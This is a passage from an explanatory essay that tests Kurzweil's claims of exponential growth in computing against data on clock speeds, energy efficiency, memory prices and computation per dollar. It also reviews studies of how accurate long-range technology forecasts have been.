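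The performance of a single processor had grown by more than 50 per cent a year for 16 years, but then growth slowed sharply. Chip makers still had twice as many transistors in each generation, so they began to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Doubling the transistors in a single core made it only about 50 per cent faster. Two cores could do twice the work, but only if programmers could divide a task into parts that run at the same time, and many existing programs were a single sequence of steps. Until 2004, old software had run faster on a new chip without any changes, but after that much of the gain depended on rewriting it.

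Today's AI processors benefit from running calculations that divide up very well. They also draw far more than 130 watts. Nvidia's B200 can draw about 1,000 watts because it is much larger than a desktop processor and has far more powerful cooling.

### Kurzweil's projection for 2016

Kurzweil's 2005 book includes a chart of clock speeds that continues to 2016. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014) point out that he took the projections from the 2002 edition of the semiconductor industry's roadmap, and that actual speeds fell far short of them.

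The previous year's edition of the roadmap shows how fast the industry expected clocks to become. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), a set of slides by one of the roadmap's contributors, lists speeds of 1.7 gigahertz (billion ticks per second) for 2001, 4.0 for 2004 and 6.7 for 2007. Its long-term figures are 11.5 gigahertz for 2010, 19.3 for 2013 and 28.8 for 2016.

The projection was accurate for three years. Intel's fastest desktop processor ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, within about 5 per cent of the roadmap. In 2016 Intel's fastest ran at around 4 gigahertz, a seventh of the projected speed.

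This forecast was reasonable by the standards of the field. It implied a doubling every 3.7 years, much slower than the yearly doubling Kurzweil claimed for computation per dollar. It also came from the engineers who would have to build the chips, and their recent record was good. The 1999 roadmap had put clock speeds at 2.1 gigahertz for 2001, and Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001) reported that manufacturers were reaching that speed on schedule. However, the success of a two-year forecast was little help in judging a fifteen-year one.

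The failure also limits the idea that chip makers kept exponential trends going by planning around them. Their shared roadmap included a plan for clock speed, but the plan did not reduce leakage. By 2009, the revised roadmap projected that clock speeds would double at most once a decade. According to Hennessy (2026), in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, the roadmap ended about ten years ago, after 25 years, because it had become "too hard".

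Muehlhauser and Rieber note that Kurzweil knew the clock speed trend had broken in 2004 and usually emphasised computation per dollar, which can keep rising when chips gain cores instead of speed. His main argument therefore does not depend on clock speed, but the chart contradicts the book's statement that "every aspect of information and information technology" grows exponentially.

### Computations per joule

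Energy efficiency is the number of computations a machine performs per joule of energy. Koomey reported in a 2010 paper that it had doubled about every 1.57 years for roughly half a century, a trend now known as Koomey's law. The battery a device needed for a fixed task therefore shrank by half about every year and a half.

In 2016 Koomey and Sam Naffziger, an engineer at the chip company AMD, looked at the data again. They found that after 2000 the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years. The difference is large over a decade:

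- Doubling every 1.57 years gives 2^(10/1.57), or about 83 times as many computations per joule.
- Doubling every 2.6 years gives 2^(10/2.6), or about 14 times as many.

By the later estimate, the slowdown had begun ten years before Koomey published the original trend. A straight line fitted the first half-century so well that a few slower years at the end hardly affected it. Any forecast based on a close long-term fit can miss a recent change in the same way, because the fit is little affected by the most recent years, which matter most for the forecast.

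Efficiency gains slowed because voltages stopped falling, and the energy a transistor uses to switch is proportional to the square of the voltage. With voltage fixed and a new generation every two years, shrinking alone would double efficiency only every four years. Efficiency actually doubled every 2.6 years, so better designs and small further reductions in voltage must have made up some of the loss. Individual companies have sometimes done better. AMD reported that its laptop processors became 31.7 times as efficient between 2014 and 2020, a doubling every 1.2 years. Koomey, who reviewed the data, credited better design and optimisation.

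A recent prototype shows how far chips have moved from Dennard's rule. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that IBM has built a chip with stacked transistors that is nearly twice as dense as the company's 2021 prototype and up to 70 per cent more energy-efficient. Under Dennard scaling, doubling the density would have made the chip 2.8 times as efficient. Even with the full 70 per cent gain, a chip of the same size with twice as many transistors would use almost 20 per cent more power at the same speed. IBM expects the technology could reach the market in about five years.

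Several related trends have also slowed. In October 2026, MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2026) introduced an article by Volkan Gurses, *How far can we push computing?*, by saying that the "easy descent" to smaller transistors had stalled. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of the article, Moore's law has slowed, Dennard scaling has ended, Koomey's law has "begun to flag", growth in the density of magnetic storage is now very slow, and growth in the capacity of optical fibre is flattening. Koomey's law started to slow earlier than "begun" suggests, since its doubling time lengthened around 2000.

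Computing is still far from the ultimate limits of physics. Erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, known as the Landauer limit, and Gurses estimates that today's chips are a little less than a million times above it. If efficiency doubled every 2.6 years, chips would reach the limit in about 50 years. Voltage stopped falling long before this limit mattered because of leakage, which is a property of one kind of switch at room temperature. Koomey thinks efficiency can still improve through better software and system design as well as smaller switches, but that this will require companies to change how they organise their work and make money.

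### Memory and disks

Growth in DRAM capacity slowed in stages. Muehlhauser and Rieber quote a textbook by John Hennessy and David Patterson, who found that the capacity of a new DRAM chip quadrupled every three years for two decades (a factor of about 100 per decade). From 1998 it doubled every two years (a factor of 32 per decade), and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once (a factor of less than six per decade).

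Muehlhauser and Rieber found a pattern in memory prices similar to the one in capacity per chip. The amount of DRAM a dollar buys grew almost exactly exponentially for many years and then more slowly. The slowdown came much earlier for SRAM, the faster and more expensive memory close to the processor. Its cost fell steeply between 1980 and 1990 and less steeply afterwards, while clock speeds were still climbing. Hennessy and Patterson attribute the DRAM slowdown to manufacturing difficulties, which have little to do with the leakage that stopped clock speeds from rising.

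The cost of storing a gigabyte on a hard disk fell exponentially for about 30 years, largely because manufacturers packed data more densely onto each disk, a trend known as Kryder's law. In October 2011, floods in Thailand destroyed several disk factories. Prices rose, and as of 2014 they had stayed comparatively flat. Companies that had set their own prices expecting storage to keep getting cheaper struggled to provide their services at those prices, and some failed to.

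Muehlhauser and Rieber attribute the break to the flood, "at least for now". The flood explains the sudden jump in prices well, but it explains the following years less well, since manufacturers can rebuild factories. Two other changes probably contributed. Mergers left only three large makers of hard disks by 2012, which weakened competition, and storage density was becoming harder to increase. Gurses's description of Kryder's law in 2026 suggests that density remained hard to increase.

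In late 2025, demand from AI pushed memory prices up sharply. AI processors use stacks of DRAM chips mounted beside the processor, and manufacturers moved production towards these stacks, leaving less capacity for ordinary memory. Shop prices for desktop memory more than doubled between September and December. That December, the American manufacturer Micron announced that it would close its consumer memory business to supply larger customers, citing demand from AI data centres. The shortage continued into 2026. If the memory a dollar buys normally doubles every four years, doubling the price cancels four years of progress.

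The buyers behind this demand include six of the biggest data-centre operators, which Gurses says were on track to spend more than $700 billion on computing infrastructure in 2026, about twice their record of the year before. He sees this as a sign that the industry now buys performance "by brute force" instead of getting it from smaller components.

### Forecasting trends that fail separately

Kurzweil cites memory and storage alongside processors to show that exponential growth does not depend on one kind of device. The record partly supports him, because the trends did not all stop together, and transistor counts kept rising after clock speeds levelled off. But this also makes the continuation of one trend poor evidence that another will continue. A forecaster in 2005 who expected transistor counts to double every two years would have done well for the next two decades, but would have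 been wrong by a factor of seven about clock speeds within eleven years, even though the two had risen together for as long as microprocessors had existed.

Knowing why a trend holds helps in judging whether it will continue. Clock speeds up to 2004 showed no sign of the coming break, but the physics of leakage, published thirty years earlier, implied that one would come. Knowing about a limit is still not enough to predict when it will be reached, and experts also believe in limits that turn out not to exist. When Dennard told a conference in 1972 that his transistor needed insulation 20 nanometres thick, many in the audience laughed because they thought 100 nanometres was close to the practical minimum. By the late 1990s engineers were using about 4 nanometres.

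Forecasters need to adjust differently for floods and shortages. No analysis of disk technology could have predicted the Thai floods, so a forecaster can only allow for such shocks with a wider range of outcomes, then watch whether prices return to their earlier trend once factories reopen. A shortage caused by demand should also ease as manufacturers add capacity, but a memory factory takes years to build. Kurzweil expects money to speed up progress, but the memory market of 2025 shows that spending can grow faster than manufacturers can add capacity. Until they catch up, a fixed budget buys less memory.

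## Has computation per dollar grown exponentially for a century?

Data sets larger than Kurzweil's suggest that computation per dollar hardly grew before the Second World War, then grew extremely fast for about sixty years, and has grown more slowly since about 2005. In 2001 Kurzweil had argued that this measure, the one he preferred for progress in computing, grew exponentially, and at an increasing rate, throughout the twentieth century.

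### Forty-nine machines

Kurzweil plotted 49 "famous calculators and computers" by the number of instructions per second that $1,000 bought, in constant dollars. They range from the tabulating machines of the 1890 US census to the personal computers of the late 1990s, and cover all five of his paradigms. The points curve upward on a logarithmic chart. He estimated from them that computation per dollar doubled every three years before 1950 and every year by 2001.

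He also fitted a formula to the points. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

The curve gives one calculation every 28 hours for 1900 and 2.5 billion per second for 2000, a 250-trillion-fold improvement. Its doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000.

The essay gives fame as its only criterion for choosing the machines. This matters most for the early decades, when there were few machines to choose from and one unusual device could change the shape of the curve.

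### A break in the 1940s

The economist William Nordhaus assembled a much larger collection in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). It includes all 253 devices for which he could find basic data on price and performance. He measured each against a person calculating by hand. His cost figures include interest, depreciation and running costs as well as the purchase price.

Nordhaus adjusted for inflation in two ways. Relative to prices in general, a calculation became 7 trillion times cheaper between 1850 and 2006. Relative to wages, which rose faster than prices, it became 73 trillion times cheaper. Over 156 years, that tenfold difference adds only 1.5 percentage points to an average improvement of about 19 per cent a year, so the choice of adjustment has little effect on the shape of the trend.

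Machines that did different jobs are harder to compare. Nordhaus rated devices made before about 1944 by their speed of addition, early computers by formulas that include memory and multiplication, and recent ones by standard sets of test programs. To check that errors had not built up from one measure to the next, he had a modern personal computer do a very large number of simple sums. It was 470 billion times as fast as a person, close to the 410 billion in his index.

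Nordhaus's rates of cost decline imply these doubling times for the computation a dollar buys:

| Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | More than a century |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years |

Computation per dollar grew so slowly before 1945 that Nordhaus could not distinguish the rate statistically from zero. A simpler comparison of typical machines in each period suggests it improved by a few per cent a year, which he considers close to the average for the whole economy. He also reports a 1946 contest in Tokyo in which a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four of five rounds.

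Nordhaus's estimates contradict the early part of Kurzweil's chart. If computation per dollar had doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, computation would have become about 10,000 times cheaper. On Nordhaus's estimates it became about 12 times cheaper, with nearly all of the improvement coming after 1945. Nordhaus considers the data reasonably reliable for only 12 of his devices from before 1940, so his early figures could be far off, but probably not by a factor of a thousand.

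Kurzweil and Nordhaus agree that computation per dollar was doubling about once a year in the years just before Kurzweil wrote. But Nordhaus's doubling times lengthened for three decades after 1955 and then fell sharply, rather than shrinking steadily towards one year. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown.

### Is the growth faster than exponential?

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues formally tested the shape of the curve. They used six series that Koh and Magee had published in 2006, covering storage, bandwidth and speed of computation, each with and without an adjustment for cost. Five of the series go back to the nineteenth century. Costs are in 2004 dollars, adjusted with an economy-wide price index.

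These series include a device only if it beat every earlier one. That avoids Kurzweil's problem of choosing which machines to include, and gaps in the data matter less. But the series leave out machines that set no record and can never fall, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary buyer could get. Magee (2007) explains in a set of slides that such measures capture every technical improvement but not how widely people adopt it.

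Koh and Magee had fitted a plain exponential to each series. Nagy and colleagues fitted a more flexible curve,

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ),

where y is performance, t is time, and α, β and λ are numbers estimated from the data. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by a fixed amount each year. With λ = −0.05, for example, it would shrink by about 0.035 years annually, so a doubling time of three years would reach zero after 87 years. At that point the formula gives infinite performance. In all six series, λ was negative by a statistically significant amount, so they rejected the plain exponential.

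They then compared this curve with two other kinds of faster-than-exponential growth:

- Kurzweil's double exponential, in which performance never becomes infinite.
- A piecewise exponential, which consists of two ordinary exponentials joined at a break, the second steeper than the first.

The piecewise exponential fit best in five of the six series, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. The double exponential came third, behind the flexible curve in four series. The differences were too small for Nagy and colleagues to choose a best model, and they warn that a model that fits past data well may not predict the future.

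A forecaster should expect progress to keep accelerating under a double exponential, but under a piecewise exponential it accelerated once and should continue at the later rate until something else changes. The piecewise pattern resembles Nordhaus's break around 1944, although Nagy and colleagues do not interpret the breaks they find as technological revolutions. Rejecting a plain exponential over a century is much weaker support for Kurzweil than it first appears, because one jump in the 1940s could be enough to cause the rejection.

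### What happened after 2005

The data behind those fits end about when clock speeds levelled off. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 for CPUs and added graphics processors. They report rates in base-ten logarithms, which makes improvement look slower than it was. Their 8 per cent a year for graphics processors corresponds to a doubling every 3.7 years. The table converts their results into doubling times for performance per dollar.

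| Period | CPUs, average of four tests | CPUs, integer work on all cores | Graphics processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | No data |
| 2005–2015 | 3.4 years | 2.8 years | 2.1 years (from 2006) |
| 2015–2022 | 21 years | 5.9 years | 3.7 years |

The 21-year figure exaggerates the slowdown because one of the four tests, the time to finish a single task in decimal arithmetic, showed costs rising after 2015. The test results also come mainly from powerful servers, and the prices come from hobbyist websites and online shops. Even so, on every test CPUs improved more slowly in each period than in the one before, whereas Kurzweil's curve requires acceleration.

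Performance per dollar grew faster for graphics processors, which perform thousands of similar calculations at once and so suit games and neural networks. *Trends in GPU price-performance*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across all graphics processors and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning.

More recent figures from Epoch AI cover specialised AI chips, weighted by how much buyers spent on each. Performance per dollar doubled every 1.7 years between 2023 and 2025, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Almost all the gain came in the second half of that period, when buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Three years with one such change is too short a period to establish a new long-run rate, but a comparison over nine years gives a similar doubling time. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025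 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance, so performance per dollar rose 37-fold.

### The model behind the curve

Kurzweil supports his double exponential with both data and a small mathematical model. The model's three quantities are the computing power a dollar buys (V), the world's knowledge of how to build computers (W), and total spending on computation (N).

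1. Computing power is proportional to knowledge: V = c₁W.
2. Computers help to produce knowledge, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power: dW/dt = c₂V.
3. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially.
4. If spending matters too, then dW/dt = c₂NV. Suppose N grows exponentially, as e^(c₄t). The growth rate of knowledge is then proportional to N, so it grows exponentially as well. This gives a double exponential.

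The derivation in the 2001 essay has an error in its last step. Kurzweil's printed solution has the form V = A × (B^(ct))^(dt), where A, B, c and d are constants. Since (B^(ct))^(dt) equals B^(cdt²), V grows faster than exponentially, but its growth rate rises only linearly. The appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, treats the model as a set of differential equations and derives a true double exponential. The curve fitted to the 49 machines was already a double exponential, so the error affects the derivation but not the forecast.

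The argument depends on advances not getting harder to make as knowledge accumulates. A more general version is dW/dt = kW^a, where k is a constant and a measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the production of more. Growth is exponential only if a is 1. If a is 0.5, knowledge eventually grows with the square of time and its doubling time keeps lengthening. If a is greater than 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date.

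In the 2005 appendix, Kurzweil considers values above 1 and rejects them because infinite knowledge seems impossible with finite matter and energy. He does not consider values below 1. He then offers another equation that also produces a double exponential, and notes that the data follow this pattern. But if he used the data to choose the equation, their agreement with it is not independent evidence for the mechanism.

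The model also assumes that knowledge about computers comes from using computers. This is plausible for modern chips, which engineers design with software, but much less so for 1910, when adding machines did little to help anyone invent better ones.

In Kurzweil's model, the growth rate of computing power is proportional to spending on computing. That growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century on his fitted curve, so spending should have risen only 3.4-fold too. But by Nordhaus's count, manufacturers made about 6,700 calculating devices in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s, and the computer industry's revenue had passed a trillion dollars by 2005. If spending had the effect the model requires, computing would have improved far faster than it did. Each extra dollar must have increased the rate of progress by less and less, a possibility the model leaves out.

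### A human brain for $1,000

Kurzweil used the curve to predict when $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a human brain. He estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He predicted that $1,000 would buy this much around 2023, but the formula gives 1.07 × 10^16 calculations per second for that year.

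The 2005 appendix halves the estimate for the brain to 10^16 but keeps the same date, because computation per dollar doubles in less than a year on this curve. It also gives 10^19 for a detailed simulation of every neuron and connection. The curve reaches that level in 2031, so a thousandfold increase in the estimate delays the date by less than nine years. With a doubling time of 1.7 years, the delay would be 17 years.

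The amount of computation $1,000 bought depends on the precision of the calculations, the number of bits used to represent each number. A 32-bit number carries about seven significant digits, while a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Neural networks often work well with low precision, and graphics processors have special circuits that do low-precision calculations much faster.

Nvidia's RTX 4080 Super, a gaming card that went on sale in January 2024 for $999, is a convenient test. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA Ada Lovelace Architecture GPUs List* gives its peak speed as 52 trillion 32-bit calculations per second. The larger RTX 4090, which listed for $1,599 in 2023, offered about the same per dollar, with 82.6 trillion according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090*. The 4080 Super's successor, the RTX 5080, appeared in 2025 at the same price and performs only slightly better, according to The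 FPS Review's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 GPU Family Specifications*. The figures for the RTX 5080 come from HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 Full Specs*.

| What $1,000 bought, in trillions of calculations per second | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4080 Super, January 2024 | 52 | 210 | 420 | 840 |
| RTX 5080 at its 2025 launch price | 56 | 225 | 450 | 900 |
| RTX 5080 at $2,000, October 2026 | 28 | 113 | 225 | 450 |
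| Average AI chip sold in early 2023 | – | 35 | 70 | – |
| Average AI chip sold in late 2025 | – | 88 | 175 | 350 |
| Kurzweil's curve for 2023 | 10,700 at an unstated precision | | | |

The rows for AI chips show Epoch AI's totals divided by the number of bits. This conversion is approximate because some chips favour one precision over another. All the figures are theoretical peaks, and real programs run more slowly.

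Before adjusting for inflation, Kurzweil's forecast was too high by a factor of about 200 for 32-bit calculations, 25 for 8-bit and 13 for 4-bit. If Kurzweil meant 2001 dollars, his $1,000 was worth about $1,700 in 2023, which reduces the 8-bit and 4-bit factors to about 15 and 7.

Kurzweil also wrote that his figures from 2000 onwards assumed neural-network calculations, which complicates the test. He expected these to cost at least 100 times less than an ordinary processor's calculations, particularly on partly analogue chips. The most generous reading treats the card's 32-bit calculations as ordinary ones and multiplies them by 100, which gives 5,200 trillion, about half the forecast. Adjusting for inflation closes most of the remaining gap.

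The card's low-precision calculations are the cheap, specialised kind Kurzweil described. The card does 8 times as many calculations at 8 bits as at 32, and 16 times as many at 4 bits, so multiplying the 32-bit figure by 100 overstates the saving several times over. Comparing the forecast with the card's 8-bit or 4-bit figures is fairer, and shows that the forecast was roughly ten times too high.

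A more cautious forecast, with computation doubling every two years, would have been too low. Starting from the curve's 2.5 billion calculations per second in 2000, it gives only 7 trillion in 2023, a seventh of what the graphics card delivered at 32 bits and a sixtieth of what it delivered at 8 bits. Kurzweil correctly expected much more than that, but the growth rate did not keep rising as he predicted.

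Kurzweil's forecasts for supercomputers were closer. He expected IBM's Blue Gene to reach 1,000 trillion calculations per second by 2005 and supercomputers to match the brain by 2010. Nordhaus records a Blue Gene machine as the world's fastest in November 2006, at 281 trillion. The fastest supercomputer passed Kurzweil's original figure for the brain in 2013, three years later than he forecast. When price-performance fell behind the curve, governments could make up the difference by buying larger machines, which someone limited to $1,000 could not do.

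Prices have since risen for that buyer. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the cheapest cards in stock in ten countries, found that prices rose 35 per cent in three months. Stockton's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (2026) reported in late October that the card cost twice its launch price. Demand for AI hardware, which had already raised memory prices, probably caused much of the increase. For now, $1,000 buys about half as much computation on a new card of this class as it did in early 2024, while Kurzweil's curve rises tenfold from 2023 to 2026.

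NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5080* page lists a more favorable figure of 1,801 trillion AI operations per second, but this counts 4-bit calculations and assumes the chip can skip half of them because they involve zeros. Even using this figure and the launch price, the card's computation per dollar is only a sixth of the forecast for 2023.

If performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years from the October 2026 price, $1,000 will buy 10^16 8-bit calculations per second in about 2036. If prices return to the earlier trend, this could happen several years sooner.

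### Does a new paradigm always take over?

Kurzweil's curve continues beyond Moore's law because he expects another technology to replace flat silicon chips. In 2001 he listed carbon nanotubes, three-dimensional silicon chips, and optical, crystalline, DNA and quantum computing as candidates. He was most enthusiastic about nanotubes, and expected one cubic inch of nanotube circuits to have the computing power of a million brains.

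The earlier successions roughly fit Kurzweil's account, in which a new paradigm arrives when the old one runs out of potential. In Nordhaus's collection, relay machines run from 1939 to 1944, vacuum tubes from 1942 to 1961, transistors from 1956 to 1979 and microprocessors from 1971 onwards. Each new technology entered use before the old one had disappeared. However, vacuum tubes replaced relays after only a few years because they were much faster, not because engineers had exhausted what relays could do.

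The overlaps also suggest judging each candidate successor by whether it is in limited use well before it is needed. The transistor was invented in 1947 and first used in computers less than ten years later. Nanotube circuits were already working in laboratories when Kurzweil wrote, but 25 years later they have not replaced silicon in commercial processors, and neither have optical, crystalline or DNA computers. Coyle and Hampton listed quantum computing as still at the research stage in 2023. Quantum computers would not be a general replacement anyway, because they offer large advantages only for particular kinds of problem.

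Three-dimensional silicon has done best. Manufacturers already stack memory chips, and they plan to stack the transistors in processors. But these chips still use silicon transistors, which have the same leakage that ended Dennard scaling, and stacking makes heat harder to remove.

Graphics processors, which were not on Kurzweil's list, contributed most to the growth of the past two decades. They arrange silicon transistors differently rather than replacing them. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* attributes the gains to higher transistor counts and better manufacturing, as well as to designs specialised for AI. Graphics processors therefore still depend on progress in the fifth paradigm.

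Kurzweil could reasonably reply that he chose computation per dollar because it includes clever design. That reply defends his choice of measure but weakens his theory of paradigms. If any change that keeps the curve rising counts as a new paradigm, a new paradigm will always appear to take over, and the theory no longer helps predict whether growth will continue.

The replacement is also incomplete, because many programs cannot divide their work into thousands of parallel pieces. Coyle and Hampton combined CPUs and graphics processors in a single index for 2015 to 2022 and found that the result depended heavily on the weight given to each. Computation per dollar doubled every 16 years if graphics processors had a weight of 5 per cent by the end of the period, and every 3.6 years if they had 50 per cent. A company training neural networks therefore saw much faster progress than one running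 older business software, even though both bought silicon chips.

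## How far ahead can an exponential trend be trusted?

Transistor counts on the largest processors followed Moore's two-year doubling rule for half a century, while clock speeds ended up far below a projection that had been accurate for three years. Such famous cases cannot show how often exponential trends last or how wrong a typical forecast is. Researchers have measured this with hindcasts, in which they make a forecast from data up to some past year and compare it with what happened next. In the first large test, forecasts of a technology's cost were typically off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. Forecasts for trends picked without hindsight would probably be less accurate, because most of the technologies with long enough records to test are ones that succeeded.

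### Six rules and 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compares six rules for predicting the cost of a technology, using yearly figures on the cost and production of 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to aluminium and beer. Each record covers 10 to 39 consecutive years, and costs are adjusted for inflation.

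| Rule | What determines the cost of a unit |
|---|---|
| Generalised Moore's law | Time: cost falls by a constant percentage each year |
| Wright's law | Cumulative production: cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles |
| Wright's law with a lag | Cumulative production up to the previous year |
| Goddard's rule | The current year's production, because large factories are cheaper per unit |
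| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's rule | The current year's production and earlier cumulative production |
| Nordhaus's rule | Time and cumulative production |

Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright, who in 1936 described how aircraft became cheaper to build as manufacturers built more of them. The usual explanation is that people learn by doing, so cumulative production is a rough measure of experience.

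For each technology, Nagy and colleagues chose a year in the past, fitted each rule to the earlier data and forecast the cost in every later year. They repeated this for every possible starting year. They measured each error as the base-ten logarithm of the ratio between the actual and forecast costs, ignoring its sign. The square root of this error grew roughly in a straight line with the number of years ahead, h:

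√(error) ≈ α + βh

α was between 0.16 and 0.19 and β between 0.024 and 0.028, depending on the rule. The paper's summary gives the growth as 2.5 per cent a year, which readers could easily mistake for the growth of the error in cost. With α = 0.17 and β = 0.025, a typical forecast is off by 9 per cent after one year, by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and by a factor of 2.8 after twenty.

Wright's law produced the best forecasts, with the generalised Moore's law close behind. Goddard's rule did worse over short periods, and Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's did worse over long ones. Nordhaus's rule fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the team left it out of the final comparison. Time and cumulative production usually rise together, so it is hard to tell from a short record how much each contributes, and misjudging their contributions can make a forecast very wrong.

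The choice of technology mattered about ten times as much as the choice of rule. Even if every technology started with the average error, errors grew at such different rates that the ten-year error would range from 14 per cent to a factor of 2.1. Beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to predict. Their costs change slowly, so a forecaster could have done fairly well by assuming no change.

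### Why time and production give the same forecast

The generalised Moore's law treats progress as something that comes with time, whatever anyone does. Wright's law ties it to production, which companies and governments can influence. Yet the two forecast almost equally well, for a reason that Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979:

1. Under the generalised Moore's law, cost falls exponentially: y = Be^(−ct), where t is time and c is the rate of decline.
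2. Suppose cumulative production also grows exponentially: x = Ae^(gt), where g is its growth rate.
3. Solving the second equation for time gives t = ln(x/A)/g.
4. Substituting this into the first gives y = B(x/A)^(−c/g). This is Wright's law, with an exponent w = c/g.

Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies cost by 2^(−w). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates that the cost of solar panels fell at an exponential rate of c = 0.121 a year while cumulative production grew at g = 0.318 a year, so w = c/g = 0.38. Cumulative production doubled about every 2.2 years, and each doubling cut the price by 23 per cent. For transistors, c/g is 0.86, and the exponent estimated directly from cost and production is 0.85.

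Production can fluctuate a great deal without disturbing this match, because a running total smooths out good and bad years. If production grows by about 10 per cent a year and its growth rate typically varies by 20 percentage points, the growth rate of cumulative production varies by only about 4.5 points. A trend plotted against cumulative production therefore looks much like the same trend plotted against time.

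Lafond and colleagues ran hindcasts for 51 technologies, and Wright's law did only slightly better than the generalised Moore's law. When one forecast was too high, the other was usually too high by a similar amount. The hindcasts also favoured Wright's law because they used actual production figures for later years. A real forecaster would have to predict production as well, which adds another source of error.

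The two laws make different predictions when the growth rate of production changes. If solar manufacturers suddenly expanded faster, Wright's law would predict a faster fall in cost, while the generalised Moore's law would predict that costs keep falling at the same rate. Nagy and colleagues had too few cases of this kind to tell which prediction is right. The answer matters to a government deciding whether to subsidise early production, since under Wright's law the subsidy makes the technology cheaper for later buyers.

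A correlation between production and cost does not prove that production lowers cost. Cheaper products also sell better, so lower costs also raise production. Lafond and colleagues cite research by Funk and Magee, who found substantial improvement in technologies that companies had hardly begun to produce. They also cite researchers who argue that companies expecting to sell more spend more on research, and that this research lowers the cost.

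Applying Wright's law also requires deciding whose production counts. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report by Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), estimates that with each doubling of capacity, the cost of an installed solar system falls by 34 per cent worldwide, 15 per cent in Brazil and 49 per cent in Europe. European installers benefit from panels that Chinese factories learned to make cheaply, so Europe's own capacity is a poor measure of the experience behind its prices. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that split water to make hydrogen, reports that forecasts with the same assumed learning rate can still differ materially, depending on how experience spreads between regions and between versions of a technology.

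### Progress as a random walk

A forecast is much more useful with a range around it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide the range should be if cost follows a random walk with drift. In this model, the natural logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

log cost this year = log cost last year − c + shock

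The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation K, the technology's yearly volatility. When K = 0.15, cost typically ends the year about 15 per cent above or below the level expected from the trend alone. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year the model predicts that progress will resume at the usual rate from the new, higher cost.

The best forecast takes the latest cost and extends the average past rate of decline. It can go wrong in two ways over a horizon of τ years:

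- New shocks accumulate. The variance of τ independent shocks is K²τ.
- The estimated drift is wrong. An average of m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster applies the same mistake τ times, which multiplies the variance by τ² and gives K²τ²/m.

The total error variance is therefore

K²(τ + τ²/m).

With K = 0.15, ten years of data and a ten-year horizon, this is 0.0225 × 20 = 0.45. Its square root is 0.67, and e^0.67 is 1.96. The one-standard-error band therefore runs from about half to about twice the forecast cost, and should contain the outcome about two-thirds of the time. The table gives the corresponding factor for other cases with K = 0.15.

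| Years ahead | Drift estimated from 10 years of data | Drift estimated from 30 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 |

The two sources of error are equal when the horizon is as long as the record. Beyond that, uncertainty about the trend itself dominates.

Fast-improving technologies tend to be more volatile. K is 0.24 for transistors and 0.38 for DRAM. But rapid improvement makes it easier to predict when a technology will reach a given threshold. Farmer and Lafond give the example of solar panels competing with a rival that costs a third as much and never gets cheaper. If panels become 10 per cent cheaper a year, they catch up after 11 years. With 33 years of data, one standard error in the price forecast corresponds to almost six years in the date. The same calculation for an 11-year transistor forecast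 gives less than two years, because the logarithm of transistor prices fell by about 0.5 a year.

Kurzweil's forecast of how much low-precision computation a dollar would buy in 2023, made 22 years earlier, was about ten times too high. With 50 years of data and a volatility between those of transistors and DRAM, the formula gives a standard error after 22 years of a factor of about four to eight, so a tenfold miss is not unusual. But Kurzweil gave a specific year for matching the brain, even though the formula implies a wide range of years.

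### Testing the error formula

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies. They estimated each trend from only six years of costs, or five yearly changes, to make as many forecasts as possible. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

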